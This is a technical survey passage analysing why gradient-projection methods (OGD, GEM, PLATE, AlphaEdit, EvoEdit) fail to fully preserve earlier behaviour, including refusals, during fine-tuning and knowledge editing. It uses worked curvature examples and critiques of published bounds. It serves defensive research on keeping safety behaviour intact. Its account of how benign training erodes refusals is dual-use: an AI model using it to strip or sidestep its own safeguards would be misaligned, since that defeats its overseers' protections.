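*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closer by splitting each step's effect on the protected loss into a first-order and a second-order term. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, on mixtures with different proportions of fine-tuning and pre-training data, then trained it further on pre-training data alone. The split applies to this last phase, in which the fine-tuning loss serves as the protected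 loss.

As the proportion of fine-tuning data rose, the second-order term became more important and the curvature along the update direction rose steadily. The paper concludes that curvature can erase fine-tuned behavior even when the two gradients do not conflict. The one-sided rule would then change nothing, and the model would still lose the behavior. If the result carries over to larger models, refusals learned from a narrow dataset would be especially hard to preserve by projection. That extrapolation is very uncertain because the model was so small, and the experiment did not apply a projection. The second-order term could also grow and still be smaller than the first-order term.

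### When the dot product is only approximately zero

In practice, g·u is rarely exactly zero because the reference gradient is estimated from a sample of examples and subject to rounding. The effect over a long run depends on whether the errors have a consistent sign. Independent errors that average zero and have typical size σ partly cancel, so their sum over T steps is typically about σ√T. If each error has a bias b, the biases add up to bT. Over 10,000 steps, random errors of 0.001 give a total of about 0.1, while a bias of 0.0001 gives a total of 1. Near a minimum, the curvature terms accumulate like a bias because none of them is negative.

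A gradient from a random batch is correct on average, but projection turns its unbiased errors into biased errors in the dot product. Suppose we add a third parameter to the valley example, so that the true gradient is (1, 2, 0) and the proposed step is (0.3, 0.1, 0). Suppose also that sampling gives (1, 2, √5) half the time and (1, 2, −√5) the other half. These average to the true gradient, but projecting the step against either one leaves a dot product of 0.25 with the true gradient, compared with zero for complete removal and 0.5 for no projection. The noise makes the reference gradient longer and turns it away from the true direction, so the formula subtracts too little. If the new task conflicts with the old behavior at most steps, some of that conflict remains after each projection.

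Ma and colleagues measured how such errors accumulate in Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained it for 128 steps to answer sentiment questions with code labels, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Before each step, they computed a fresh gradient on 12 stored examples and applied the one-sided rule to the optimizer's proposed step. They tracked the loss on 12 different examples of the old behavior. The sums below are averages over eight runs.

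| Source of the change in loss | Sum over 128 steps |
|---|---|
| Dot product with the gradient of the stored examples | −0.521 |
| Difference between that gradient and the gradient of the tracked examples | +0.463 |
| Finite length of the steps | +0.328 |
| Total | +0.270 |

The constraint worked as intended on the stored examples, where the linear terms lowered the loss. But the differences between the two sets of examples summed to 0.463, which offset most of this gain. Independent errors centered on zero would tend to average out over eight runs, so this sum suggests a bias. Training on the same new task probably keeps degrading parts of the old behavior that the 12 stored examples don't capture. With 48 stored examples, the total change was close to zero (−0.02, 95% interval −0.16 to 0.11).

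The finite steps alone contributed more than the total rise, which is the best available indication that curvature matters even when the gradient is fresh. But Ma and colleagues calculated the 0.328 figure by subtracting the linear estimate from the measured change in loss, so it includes numerical errors in the losses, the gradients and the recorded steps as well as the effect of curvature.

### Does training limit the curvature by itself?

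All of these bounds depend on β, and a well-known result describes how large curvature becomes during training. Along a direction with curvature λ, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the original distance, so the model moves farther away. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes how, at a constant learning rate, the largest curvature usually falls early on, then climbs to about 2/η and fluctuates around that level without the training diverging. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

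The same mechanism doesn't hold β at 2/η, because it concerns the loss that training is reducing. When that loss has too much curvature, the steps overshoot and move the model to a flatter region. A projected step doesn't descend the protected loss, so high curvature there causes no overshooting, and nothing moves the model away from it. The relevant quantity is the curvature of the protected loss along steps that reduce a different loss, which Kalra and colleagues estimated for Adam's updates.

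The edge of stability does matter indirectly, because pre-training determines the curvature at the start of fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues tracked a related measure across the published training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. It fell early in training, then kept rising as the learning rate declined. Watts and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate in pre-training and a shorter final decay both reduced forgetting in later fine-tuning, even where they made the original model slightly worse. These findings are relevant if the protected loss resembles the pre-training loss, as it would for general knowledge. They are less informative about refusals, which a model usually learns later from other data.

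The new-task loss may also reach the edge of stability during fine-tuning. Its curvature would then be about 2/η, which is too high for the bound βηD to apply. The model would keep overshooting back and forth along the direction of highest curvature without its steps getting shorter, and under the equality rule such movements keep raising the protected loss.

### Stepping back to the surface

Mathematicians met the same problem in constrained optimization, where the aim is to minimize one function while keeping another at a fixed value. Goyens and Feppon (2026), in *The Riemannian Landing Method*, trace the geometric approach to J. B. Rosen's gradient projection method of 1960 and 1961. For a curved constraint, Rosen's method projects the gradient onto the directions tangent to the constraint surface, as the equality rule does. Finite steps along a tangent leave a curved surface, so later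 versions of the 1970s added a correction at right angles to it. For a single protected loss that should stay at its original value L₀, the correction is

−((L − L₀)/‖g‖²) g

In the valley, the first projected step raised L from 3 to 3.024, where the gradient is (1.04, 1.6). The correction is about (−0.007, −0.011), roughly 6% as long as the projected step. It lowers the loss to 3.0002, leaving about 1% of the increase. The only additional number the developer needs is the original loss, 3.

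Tanabe's algorithm applies the correction only when necessary. It follows the surface with a more accurate integration method, which evaluates the projected gradient several times per step, and checks the constraints after each step. If the new point is too far off the surface, the algorithm either repeats the step at a shorter length or moves the point back while holding the objective constant. More recent "landing" methods move along the surface and back toward it in every step. They add a multiple of −(L − L₀)g to the projected step, so the correction grows as L drifts further from L₀, and the model approaches the surface gradually. Goyens and Feppon prove that a version with adaptive step lengths converges to a point that satisfies the constraints.

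The standard GEM, A-GEM and OGD formulas leave out this correction. Replay also pulls the model toward the old behavior, but does so whether or not the old loss has risen.

The correction is less straightforward for a behavior that starts at the exact minimum of its protected loss. The gradient is zero there, so Tanabe's assumption of linearly independent constraint gradients fails. On the circle with L₀ = 0, each correction moves the model halfway back to the origin and cuts L to a quarter of its value. If the developer corrects after every tangent step of length s, L settles at s²/6 instead of continuing to grow, but the model also stays within about 0.6 of a step length of its starting point. It can learn the new task only by moving in directions where the protected loss is nearly flat, and this loss has no such directions.

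## What happens when the protected directions are measured once and then reused?

OGD measures its reference gradients at the end of an old task and reuses them throughout the next one. As training moves the parameters away from the point of measurement, the stored gradients become less accurate. Taking shorter steps does not eliminate the resulting error.

Suppose the developer measured the gradient g₀ of the protected loss at θ₀, and training has since moved the parameters by d. The fresh gradient is now approximately g₀ + Hd. Projection makes g₀·u zero, so the linear effect of the next step is

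g·u ≈ dᵀHu

The first-order error from reusing gradients measured at θ₀ is zero for the first step and tends to grow in proportion to the distance from θ₀. If the developer halves every step and takes twice as many, this error halves at each step, so its total over the same path stays the same. If the developer remeasured the gradients before each step, only second-order error would remain, and its total would halve.

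If H is constant, the stale linear terms and the curvature terms add up to exactly ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the total displacement since the measurement. The number of steps does not appear in this formula. The same formula applies to ordinary fine-tuning from a minimum of the protected loss, except that here Δ has no component along g₀.

In the valley 0.1x₁² + 2x₂² from the earlier sections, repeating the projected step (0.2, −0.1) ten times raises the loss from 3 to 5.4, even though every step is orthogonal to the original gradient (1, 2). Taking a hundred steps a tenth as long also raises it to 5.4.

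### A valley with a curved floor

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and one protected output, f = y − 0.1x², whose correct value is 0. The protected loss, 50f², is zero everywhere along the parabola y = 0.1x², so the model could reach any value of x without increasing this loss. Training starts at (0, 0), and the new task requires a larger x.

The gradient of f is (−0.2x, 1), which is (0, 1) at the start. If a developer stores this vector and projects every later update against it, the model cannot move in y. It moves along the x-axis while the valley floor curves away from it. The output is −0.1 and the loss is 0.5 at x = 1, and the output is −0.4 and the loss is 8 at x = 2, regardless of how many steps the model took to get there.

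Now suppose the developer recomputes the gradient of f before each of 100 equal steps in x. The projection then makes y rise as x grows, so the model nearly follows the floor. Each step increases x by 0.02 and changes f by −0.1 × 0.02² = −0.00004. After 100 steps, the output is −0.004 and the loss is 0.0008.

Refreshing the protected directions less often gives results in between. If the model moves a distance ℓ in x between two refreshes, f changes by −0.1ℓ².

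| Refresh interval | Gradients computed | Output at x = 2 | Protected loss at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 | −0.004 | 0.0008 |
| 10 steps | 10 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 50 steps | 2 | −0.2 | 2 |
| Never refreshed | 1 | −0.4 | 8 |

Measuring the protected directions ten times as often during training cuts the output error to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth. Even measuring them again just once, halfway through, reduces the loss by three quarters.

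### The refresh interval

A language model's reference gradient can be wrong for several reasons at once. Ma and colleagues separate them with an exact identity. Let L be the loss on the behavior the developer cares about, Q the loss on the probe set, and c the stored gradient of Q. The current gradient of L equals c + (∇Q − c) + (∇L − ∇Q), because the added terms cancel. Taking the dot product with each step and summing over the run gives

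L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = Σ c·u + Σ (∇Q − c)·u + Σ (∇L − ∇Q)·u + Σ R

where R is the part of the change that comes from the finite length of a step.

| Term | Name | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| c·u | Cached constraint | Projection, which makes it zero under the equality rule |
| (∇Q − c)·u | Staleness | More frequent refreshes |
| (∇L − ∇Q)·u | Probe mismatch | A more representative probe set |
| R | Finite-step remainder | Shorter steps |

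Projection controls only the cached constraint, so a dot product of zero at every step in the training log does not limit how much drift the other three terms can cause.

Ma and colleagues also derive a limit on the drift for a given refresh interval. Suppose that the probe set represents the behavior perfectly, the curvature is at most β, every step has length s, and the developer refreshes the gradient every r steps. The gradient can change by at most βjs in the j steps after a refresh, so staleness adds at most βjs² to the loss at the next step. The finite-step remainder adds at most ½βs². Over a block of r steps these sum to ½βr²s², and over a run of T steps they give

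drift ≤ ½βrTs²

This bound is r times the bound for fresh gradients. For a path of length S = Ts, it equals ½β × rs × S, where rs is the distance the model travels between refreshes. With β = 1 and a path of length 10 covered in 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.005 with fresh gradients, 0.5 with a refresh every 100 steps, and 50 with no refresh. For a fixed path length, cutting the learning rate lowers the bound only if the developer also refreshes more often per unit of distance, which means computing more gradients in total.

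Probe mismatch can add as much as mS to the limit, where m is the largest difference between the gradients of L and Q. Neither refreshing the gradient nor taking shorter steps reduces this part. In one set of experiments, Ma and colleagues found that a Mistral model lost over 95% of its old answers whether they refreshed the gradient at every step or every eighth step.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Ma and colleagues construct a case that reaches it. They reuse the circular loss ½‖θ‖² and store its gradient, which points straight out from the center, at the start of each block. Every proposed step has an outward part and a sideways part, and projection removes the outward part. The model moves *r* times in the same sideways direction, each time by a distance of *a* times the radius at the start of the block. By Pythagoras's theorem, the block multiplies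 the loss by 1 + *r*²*a*².

With a = 0.01 and r = 100, the loss doubles in each block, even though every step is exactly orthogonal to the stored gradient. With fresh gradients, a hundred steps of the same relative length would multiply the loss by only 1.01. Staleness therefore accounts for 99% of the increase in the stored-gradient case, and the finite-step remainder accounts for the other 1%. The example shows what the constraint permits, but real training is unlikely to push a model in the worst direction in every block.

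Another of their constructions shows that reusing a stored gradient can change a model's answer. A classifier with two parameters chooses between two classes, and the correct class leads by a margin of 1 − ½‖θ‖². The model starts at (1, 0) with a margin of 0.5. Eight steps of length 0.2, all orthogonal to the stored gradient, take it to (1, 1.6), where the margin is −0.78 and the answer is wrong. If the gradient were recomputed before each step, the margin after eight orthogonal steps would be 0.34 and the answer would still be right. The probe set and the protected example are identical here, so better coverage would not have helped.

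### Why stored output gradients do less damage

In the curved valley example, the developer stored the gradient of the output f because the gradient of the loss 50f² is zero at the start.

With the output gradient fixed, the error in f after a distance d is 0.1d². The loss is proportional to the square of this error, so it increases by 0.5d⁴. Without protection, the model could move the same distance in y, which would increase the loss by 50d².

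| Distance | No protection, movement in y | Fixed output gradient, movement in x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The same argument works for any model with a squared loss and zero error. Steps orthogonal to the gradient of every output change the outputs only at second order, so the loss rises only at fourth order in distance. This is a strong reason to store output gradients when the model will stay near where they were measured. The reason is much weaker for long runs, since doubling the distance multiplies the rise in loss by sixteen.

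A small change in the outputs may also leave the behavior unchanged. Ma and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this in a model that always picks its most likely token. At each token of an old answer, the margin is the gap between the logit of the correct token and the next highest logit. The model will produce the same text if every logit at each of these positions changes by less than half the margin there. For example, if the smallest margin in an answer is 0.4 and the logits drift by at most 0.1d² at distance d, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same up to a distance of about 1.4. Because the condition has to hold at every token of every answer, it may fail at the position with the smallest margin long before it would fail at one with an average margin.

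The fourth-order argument also depends on the initial error being zero. Suppose the curved valley starts at y = −0.01, so f is slightly wrong from the beginning. The loss is then 50(0.01 + 0.1x²)² = 0.005 + 0.1x² + 0.5x⁴. The damage now starts at second order, and at x = 0.1 it is about twenty times what it was with zero initial error.

The Hessian of a loss is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the first-order change in the outputs and vanishes when a step is orthogonal to every output gradient. The second is the curvature of the outputs, weighted by how sensitive the loss on each example is to its outputs. Language models never reach exactly zero error under their usual loss, so the second part never vanishes completely.

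Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, uses the first part to bound forgetting. Let ε be the largest first-order change in the outputs that an allowed step of length 1 can cause, measured as a root mean square over the old data. Let b be the maximum curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. If the old loss is at a minimum and the contribution of output curvature is negligible, then the curvature of the loss along any allowed direction is at most bε², and

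forgetting over a distance ρ ≤ ½bε²ρ² + third-order terms

Assuming a link between the loss's curvature and changes in the outputs, Cosentino also proves that if ε is not zero, some allowed direction raises the old loss by at least a constant times ε²ρ². Nearly orthogonal steps can therefore still raise the old loss at second order.

In the curved valley, b is 100. If a small error in the stored gradient lets each unit of movement change f by 0.05, the bound on the resulting damage at a distance ρ is 0.125ρ². At a distance of 0.1 this is 0.00125, or 25 times the damage from the curved floor. At a distance of 1 it is 0.125, a quarter of the damage from the curved floor. Measuring the directions accurately therefore matters more when a developer expects the parameters to move only a little, while refreshing them matters more for a long run.

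The bound covers only one of the two parts of the Hessian. Cosentino measured both parts along 1,890 directions in a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The part that the bound covers was about 0.3% as large as the total curvature in the median direction, and about 5% along the directions that PLATE allows. The neglected part dominated in both cases, so the bound does not work as a numerical guarantee for this network. Cosentino treats it as a design principle, which seems reasonable.

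PLATE fine-tunes a model without any old data. It estimates the protected directions from the original weights, on the theory that directions that many neurons respond to were important in pre-training. It then lets each layer change only along input directions that the frozen neurons barely respond to. PLATE chooses these directions before training and keeps them fixed for the whole task.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning problems with PLATE raised mathematics scores by about 13 points and hardly changed the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix, produced the same gain in mathematics but lowered the IFEval score by about 16 points. The choice of input directions, not just their number, seems to matter. When Cosentino replaced them with random directions in Qwen2.5-3B, the model's predictions on ordinary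 English text drifted two to three times as far.

PLATE recomputes its protected directions from the updated weights after each task in a sequence. Accuracy on the first of four digit tasks still fell from 97.3% to 90.9%. Directions that became outdated during a task or errors in the original estimate could explain the drop, and the test does not distinguish between them.

### When stored gradients stay correct

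Reusing the protected directions introduces no error if a model's outputs are linear in its parameters, as in linear regression. Min, Ahn and Azizan (2022) prove in *One-Pass Learning via Bridging Orthogonal Gradient Descent and Recursive Least-Squares* that, in this case, projected steps of any size leave the predictions on all earlier examples unchanged. Their method therefore takes a single step per new example, sized to fit that example perfectly.

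Storing output gradients rather than an average loss gradient is essential here. The circular loss ½‖θ‖² from the counterexample is the squared loss of a linear model on two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and correct outputs of zero. Ma and colleagues' construction projects against the gradient of the total loss, and the loss doubles in each block. OGD would store both output gradients, which span the plane, so it would block all movement. The loss could not rise, but the model could not learn anything either.

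Peng and colleagues extend their result on OGD and linear regression to GPM and Adam-NSCL. These methods converge approximately to the same kind of solution and differ mainly in how they approximate and store the projection.

Very wide neural networks can behave almost as if they were linear in their parameters. In this lazy regime, a network can produce a given change in its output by moving each of its many parameters very slightly, so the output gradients change little. The theory of the lazy regime uses the neural tangent kernel, which consists of the dot products between the output gradients of different examples. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width.

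In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove that if OGD stores an old example's output gradient, training on any number of later tasks leaves the model's output on that example as it was at the end of the example's own task. The theorem assumes that the network equals its linear approximation around its initial parameters. Protecting all of the old training data also requires enough memory to store a gradient for every example. For examples outside the training data, they prove an upper bound on OGD's expected loss. This bound lacks the forgetting term that appears in the bound for ordinary training, but it doesn't guarantee that the outputs on those examples stay fixed.

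In the paper's experiments, OGD forgot less on the stored examples when the network had more hidden units, as the theory predicts. To test staleness, Abbana Bennani and colleagues introduced OGD+, which also keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients at the end of each task. The table below shows the average drop in accuracy on old tasks, in percentage points, over sequences of 10 to 20 image-classification tasks.

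| Benchmark | Parameters per training example | Forgetting with OGD | Forgetting with OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200 | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the gradients halved forgetting on Rotated MNIST and cut it by more than a third on Permuted MNIST. This is good evidence that stale gradients caused much of the forgetting in those two networks, but it is probably not conclusive, because OGD+ also protects more directions than OGD. As specified in the paper, OGD+ adds the new gradients to the old ones without deleting any.

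On the two benchmarks with more parameters per example, recomputing made no clear difference. Abbana Bennani and colleagues conclude that the gradients changed less there, as the lazy regime would imply. They may be right, but both methods still lost 13 to 22 points. If the gradients were nearly constant, most of this forgetting must have another cause, such as a memory too small to represent the old tasks or the lack of any protection for the logits of the wrong classes. Alternatively, the gradients may have changed a lot within each task, between the refreshes of OGD+. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

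A language model with three billion parameters and 1,000 fine-tuning examples has three million parameters per example, far more than any of these networks. This ratio alone does not show that the model's gradients stay constant, because a high learning rate or a long run can move even a large model far enough to change them. A developer can check by recomputing a few stored gradients late in training and measuring how much their directions have changed.

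### Editing facts with a fixed projector

Knowledge editing applies a reused projection to language models, often thousands of times in a row. It aims to change individual facts in a trained model without retraining it. Many editing methods treat certain linear layers as a memory. Each layer's input is a key k, which encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in". Its output is a value v, which encodes the answer, such as "Paris". An edit changes the layer's weight matrix W so that the key for a given fact produces a new value.

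Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect the existing facts in three steps:

1. Collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀, and find the directions that these keys hardly use. In practice, these are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01.
2. Build the matrix P that projects onto those directions. This happens once, before any editing.
3. For each batch of edits, find a change Δ that gives the new keys K₁ their new values V₁, and add ΔP to the weights.

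This is the condition that GPM and Adam-NSCL impose on a layer's inputs, and it holds exactly only if the 100,000 keys have no component at all in the chosen directions. The keys of facts that the model has learned through editing are not in K₀, so AlphaEdit protects them in a weaker way. It chooses Δ to minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where Kₚ contains the keys of all earlier edits. The last term penalizes changes to those facts but does not forbid them.

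Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, replace this penalty with a projector that changes as editing goes on. After each batch, EvoEdit finds the directions within the allowed space that the new keys use, and removes them:

P_new = P_old − QQᵀ

where the columns of Q are the directions to remove. Later edits then leave both the original facts and the edited ones alone, apart from the small components that the method discards for numerical stability. The update works only on the new keys, so it is cheap. For 500 single edits to Llama-3-8B, EvoEdit took about 660 seconds and AlphaEdit about 1,310. Recomputing the whole projector from all the keys is also possible, but Lyu and colleagues argue that rounding errors make the result unreliable.

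Both papers test on CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model prefers the new answer to the old one, and generalization is the same share for reworded prompts. Specificity measures whether the model still handles related facts that nobody edited. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Edits | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
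|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| 2,000 | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| 2,000 | EvoEdit | 99.7% | 94.9% | 70.0% |
| 10,000 | AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 58.3% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 | EvoEdit | 98.3% | 91.2% | 63.9% |

After 2,000 edits the two methods are almost equal, but after 10,000 the fixed projector has failed. Efficacy compares only two answers, so a model choosing between them at random would score about 50%, not far below AlphaEdit's 66.8%.

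Damage to early edits can appear much sooner. Lyu and colleagues applied 2,000 edits one at a time, then rechecked the first 100. Accuracy on those first facts had dropped by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit. In the table, AlphaEdit scores 98.9% after the same number of edits. One likely reason for the difference is that Fang and colleagues applied theirs in batches of 100, which changes the weights only 20 times instead of 2,000.

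Lyu and colleagues call this problem null-space drift. It differs from staleness in the curved valley because the layer is linear. Its response to a fixed key has no curvature, so the directions that protect the original keys remain valid. But each edit adds facts that need protection, while P stays the same. This is closer to probe mismatch in Ma and colleagues' decomposition. EvoEdit's advantage is therefore evidence for updating the list of what to protect, and weaker evidence about how fast gradients go stale.

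Updating the protected directions did not prevent a loss of specificity, which was about 20 points lower than in the original model after 2,000 edits with either method. The related facts in the specificity test have keys similar to those of the edited facts. Many of them were probably not among the 100,000 in the sample, so an edit can change them without violating the constraint. EvoEdit also shrinks the allowed space with each batch, so a long enough sequence of edits would leave little room for new ones.

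Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity, then extended the sequence to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. They also found that large-scale editing made the models worse at general language tasks and at refusing harmful requests. AlphaEdit's sample consisted of facts from Wikipedia, so the constraint never covered refusals directly. To preserve refusals, a developer would at least have to add the keys from harmful requests to K₀ before computing the projector.

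## Can the new task's own curvature turn training toward the protected directions?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer et al.) argues that curvature in the new-task loss can turn fine-tuning from a direction that is harmless to refusals toward a harmful one, because the direction of steepest descent changes during training. This is separate from curvature in the protected loss, which makes stored reference gradients go out of date. The paper concludes that projecting updates away from sensitive directions gives only temporary protection. The turning is a real danger in ordinary fine-tuning, but it can't move a model along directions that the developer projects out at every step, so the conclusion about projection needs a different argument.

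### The directions that refusals depend on

Springer and colleagues measure damage as the divergence between the output probabilities of the fine-tuned model and those of the original, which they assume behaves ideally. Like the protected loss of Yi and colleagues, this divergence starts at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. For a small parameter change δ, the damage is approximately

½δᵀFδ

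where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the output probabilities. F is also the Hessian of the divergence at the starting point. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. The sensitive subspace consists of all combinations of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

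If k is small, a random step lies almost entirely outside this subspace. In a model with n parameters, an average of k/n of the step's squared length falls within the subspace. With ten sensitive directions and three billion parameters, that is one part in 300 million. Springer and colleagues prove that a random step of length s causes expected damage of s²/(2n) times the sum of F's eigenvalues, which is tiny if a few eigenvalues dominate. But fine-tuning steps are not random, and earlier experiments found that refusals fell sharply within 100 steps of harmless training. We therefore need to explain how these structured steps reach such a small subspace.

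### The Alignment Instability Condition

The explanation depends on the starting point having three properties, which Springer and colleagues together call the Alignment Instability Condition. Let h and K be the gradient and Hessian of the new-task loss, and let P be the projection onto the sensitive subspace.

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The k largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to no more than a small number ε.
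2. **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, the new-task gradient is nearly orthogonal to the sensitive subspace: ‖Ph‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The new-task gradient turns toward the sensitive subspace as training proceeds: ‖√F PKh‖ ≥ γ, where √F has the same eigenvectors as F and the square roots of its eigenvalues.

The vector Kh in the third condition describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move along it. Suppose that training takes very short steps, and let t be the number of steps times the learning rate. The parameters start out moving at velocity −h. By time t they have moved by about −th, so the gradient has changed by −tKh and the velocity by +tKh. Adding up the movement over time gives

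θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −th + (t²/2)Kh

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, by the second condition. The other term does have one, by the third condition, so displacement into the subspace grows like t². Damage is proportional to the square of that displacement, which gives

damage ≈ ⅛γ²t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies this damage by sixteen. If the initial gradient had a substantial component in the subspace, displacement would instead grow like t and damage like t². Even a small initial component dominates at very short times, so the quartic term becomes larger only later.

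### A path that bends

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and starts at (0, 0). The new-task loss is −x − 0.1xy and the protected loss is 50y². The new-task gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so training begins by increasing x. The protected loss doesn't change with x. Its curvature along y is 100, so the sensitive subspace is the y-axis, and the first step is exactly orthogonal to it.

The slope of the new-task loss in y is −0.1x, which is zero at the start. As x grows, the slope becomes negative, so training increases y as well. After time t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t².

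| Time | y | Protected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 32.9 |

A developer who compared the two losses only at the start would have found no conflict. The formula also fits well. Here γ is √100 × 0.1 = 1, so the predicted damage is 0.125t⁴.

### When the protected directions bend too

The published proof of the quartic law has a gap. The proof takes half the squared displacement into the sensitive subspace, which is of order t⁴, and subtracts an error of order t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the subtraction can cancel the whole bound.

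The curved valley from the previous section shows that the gap matters. Its protected loss is 50(y − 0.1x²)², which has the same gradient and the same Fisher matrix at the origin as 50y². If the new-task loss is −x − 0.2xy, γ is 2 and the formula predicts damage of 8 at time 2. The actual damage is about 0.01, because y grows as 0.1t² and the path follows the valley floor. If the new-task loss is −x + 0.2xy instead, the path bends away from the floor and the damage is 34. The three conditions hold with the same constants in both cases. They determine how fast the path bends, but the damage also depends on whether the protected directions bend with it.

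Springer and colleagues say in their main text that rotation of the sensitive subspace introduces only constant factors and lower-order corrections. An appendix extends the quartic law to a rotating subspace if γ exceeds a constant that grows with the speed of rotation. The curved valley does not meet this condition. The main theorem would have to include the condition, and the t³ error would still need better treatment.

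This weakens the claim of inevitability more than the practical warning. There is no particular reason to expect training on a mathematics dataset to follow the valley floor of the model's refusal loss. If the training path and the valley floor curve independently, the distance between them will usually grow like t², and the damage like t⁴.

### Starting orthogonal and staying orthogonal

The second condition restricts only the first gradient, and the theorem then follows training that nobody projects. Suppose that the developer instead removes the component in a fixed sensitive subspace from every step u. Then Pu = 0 each time, and the total displacement into the subspace is

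P(θ_T − θ₀) = Σ Pu = 0

This holds for any number of steps of any length, however strongly the new-task loss curves. The new-task gradient may still turn toward the subspace, but the projection removes that component before the parameters move. In the straight valley, y and the protected loss both stay at zero. The new-task loss at time 2 is −2 instead of −2.05, so the projection reduces progress by less than 3%. If the projection removes only 90% of the component at each step, y still grows a tenth as fast as it would without projection, and the damage at time 2 is 0.02 instead of 2.

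The table compares the protected loss at time 2 under three ways of training, all with very short steps.

| Protected loss | New-task loss | No projection | Fixed projection along y | Projection refreshed at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50y² | −x − 0.1xy | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50(y − 0.1x²)² | −x − 0.2xy | 0.01 | 8 | About 0 |
| 50(y − 0.1x²)² | −x + 0.2xy | 34 | 8 | About 0 |

In the second row, the fixed projection causes nearly all of the damage by holding y at zero, which is the staleness problem from the previous section. The damage is 8 whichever way the new task pushes y, so the coupling between the two losses does not contribute to it.

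Damage under a fixed projection can also come from directions that the projection leaves out because their eigenvalues are too small. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, uses the same formula, ½δᵀFδ, and describes the safe updates as an ellipsoid. Suppose that F has an eigenvalue of 100 along y and 0.01 along x, and that the developer tolerates damage of up to 0.5. The safe region is then an ellipse that extends 0.1 from the starting point along y and 10 along x. Projecting out y lets the model move much farther before it reaches that limit, but damage still builds up along x. A movement of 2 along x causes damage of 0.02, and a movement of 20 causes damage of 2, which is over the limit. If the model moves at a steady speed, this damage grows like t².

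How much curvature a projection leaves unprotected depends on how concentrated F is. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated F separately for individual weight matrices, using gradients on 100 safety examples. On average, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64, and the five largest accounted for 66%. For science questions, the shares were 27% and 52%. Refusals seem to depend on fewer directions than general knowledge, but projecting out the top five directions in each matrix would still leave about a third of this measured curvature unprotected.

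Even when safety is concentrated in a few directions, those directions may also affect other behavior. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) found in five Llama and Qwen models that subspaces which amplify safe behavior also amplify useful behavior. The low-rank condition can still hold, because it doesn't require the sensitive directions to affect only safety. But removing those directions from every update may then impair the new task by much more than the 3% in the example.

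### The claim about null-space defenses

If the protected subspace is fixed and every step is projected exactly, the displacement into that subspace is zero. Springer and colleagues write that null-space projection gives temporary protection before curvature bends the path back into sensitive subspaces, which is wrong in this case. Elsewhere they write that the path bends back unless the developer keeps updating the projection to track the changing subspace. That claim is more defensible, but it depends on the protected directions rotating, and none of their theorems shows that rotation causes damage. Rotation appears only as a term they subtract from the lower bound for unprojected training. None of their theorems covers a path made of projected steps.

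Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), whose group includes Springer, make a narrower claim in the abstract of what appears to be a June 2026 revision. They describe the same condition and a quartic onset of damage. In the February abstract, curvature "systematically steers" training into sensitive regions, whereas in the June abstract it "can induce" such drift, and the results give sufficient conditions under which "static first-order protection can fail".

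"Static" protection could mean checking for conflict once, before training, which fails in the worked example. It could also mean projecting out a fixed subspace at every step, which fails only if there is rotation or some eigenvalues were neglected. According to the June abstract, the three properties guarantee degradation. The curved valley is a reason to doubt that they guarantee quartic degradation, unless the revised condition also limits rotation.

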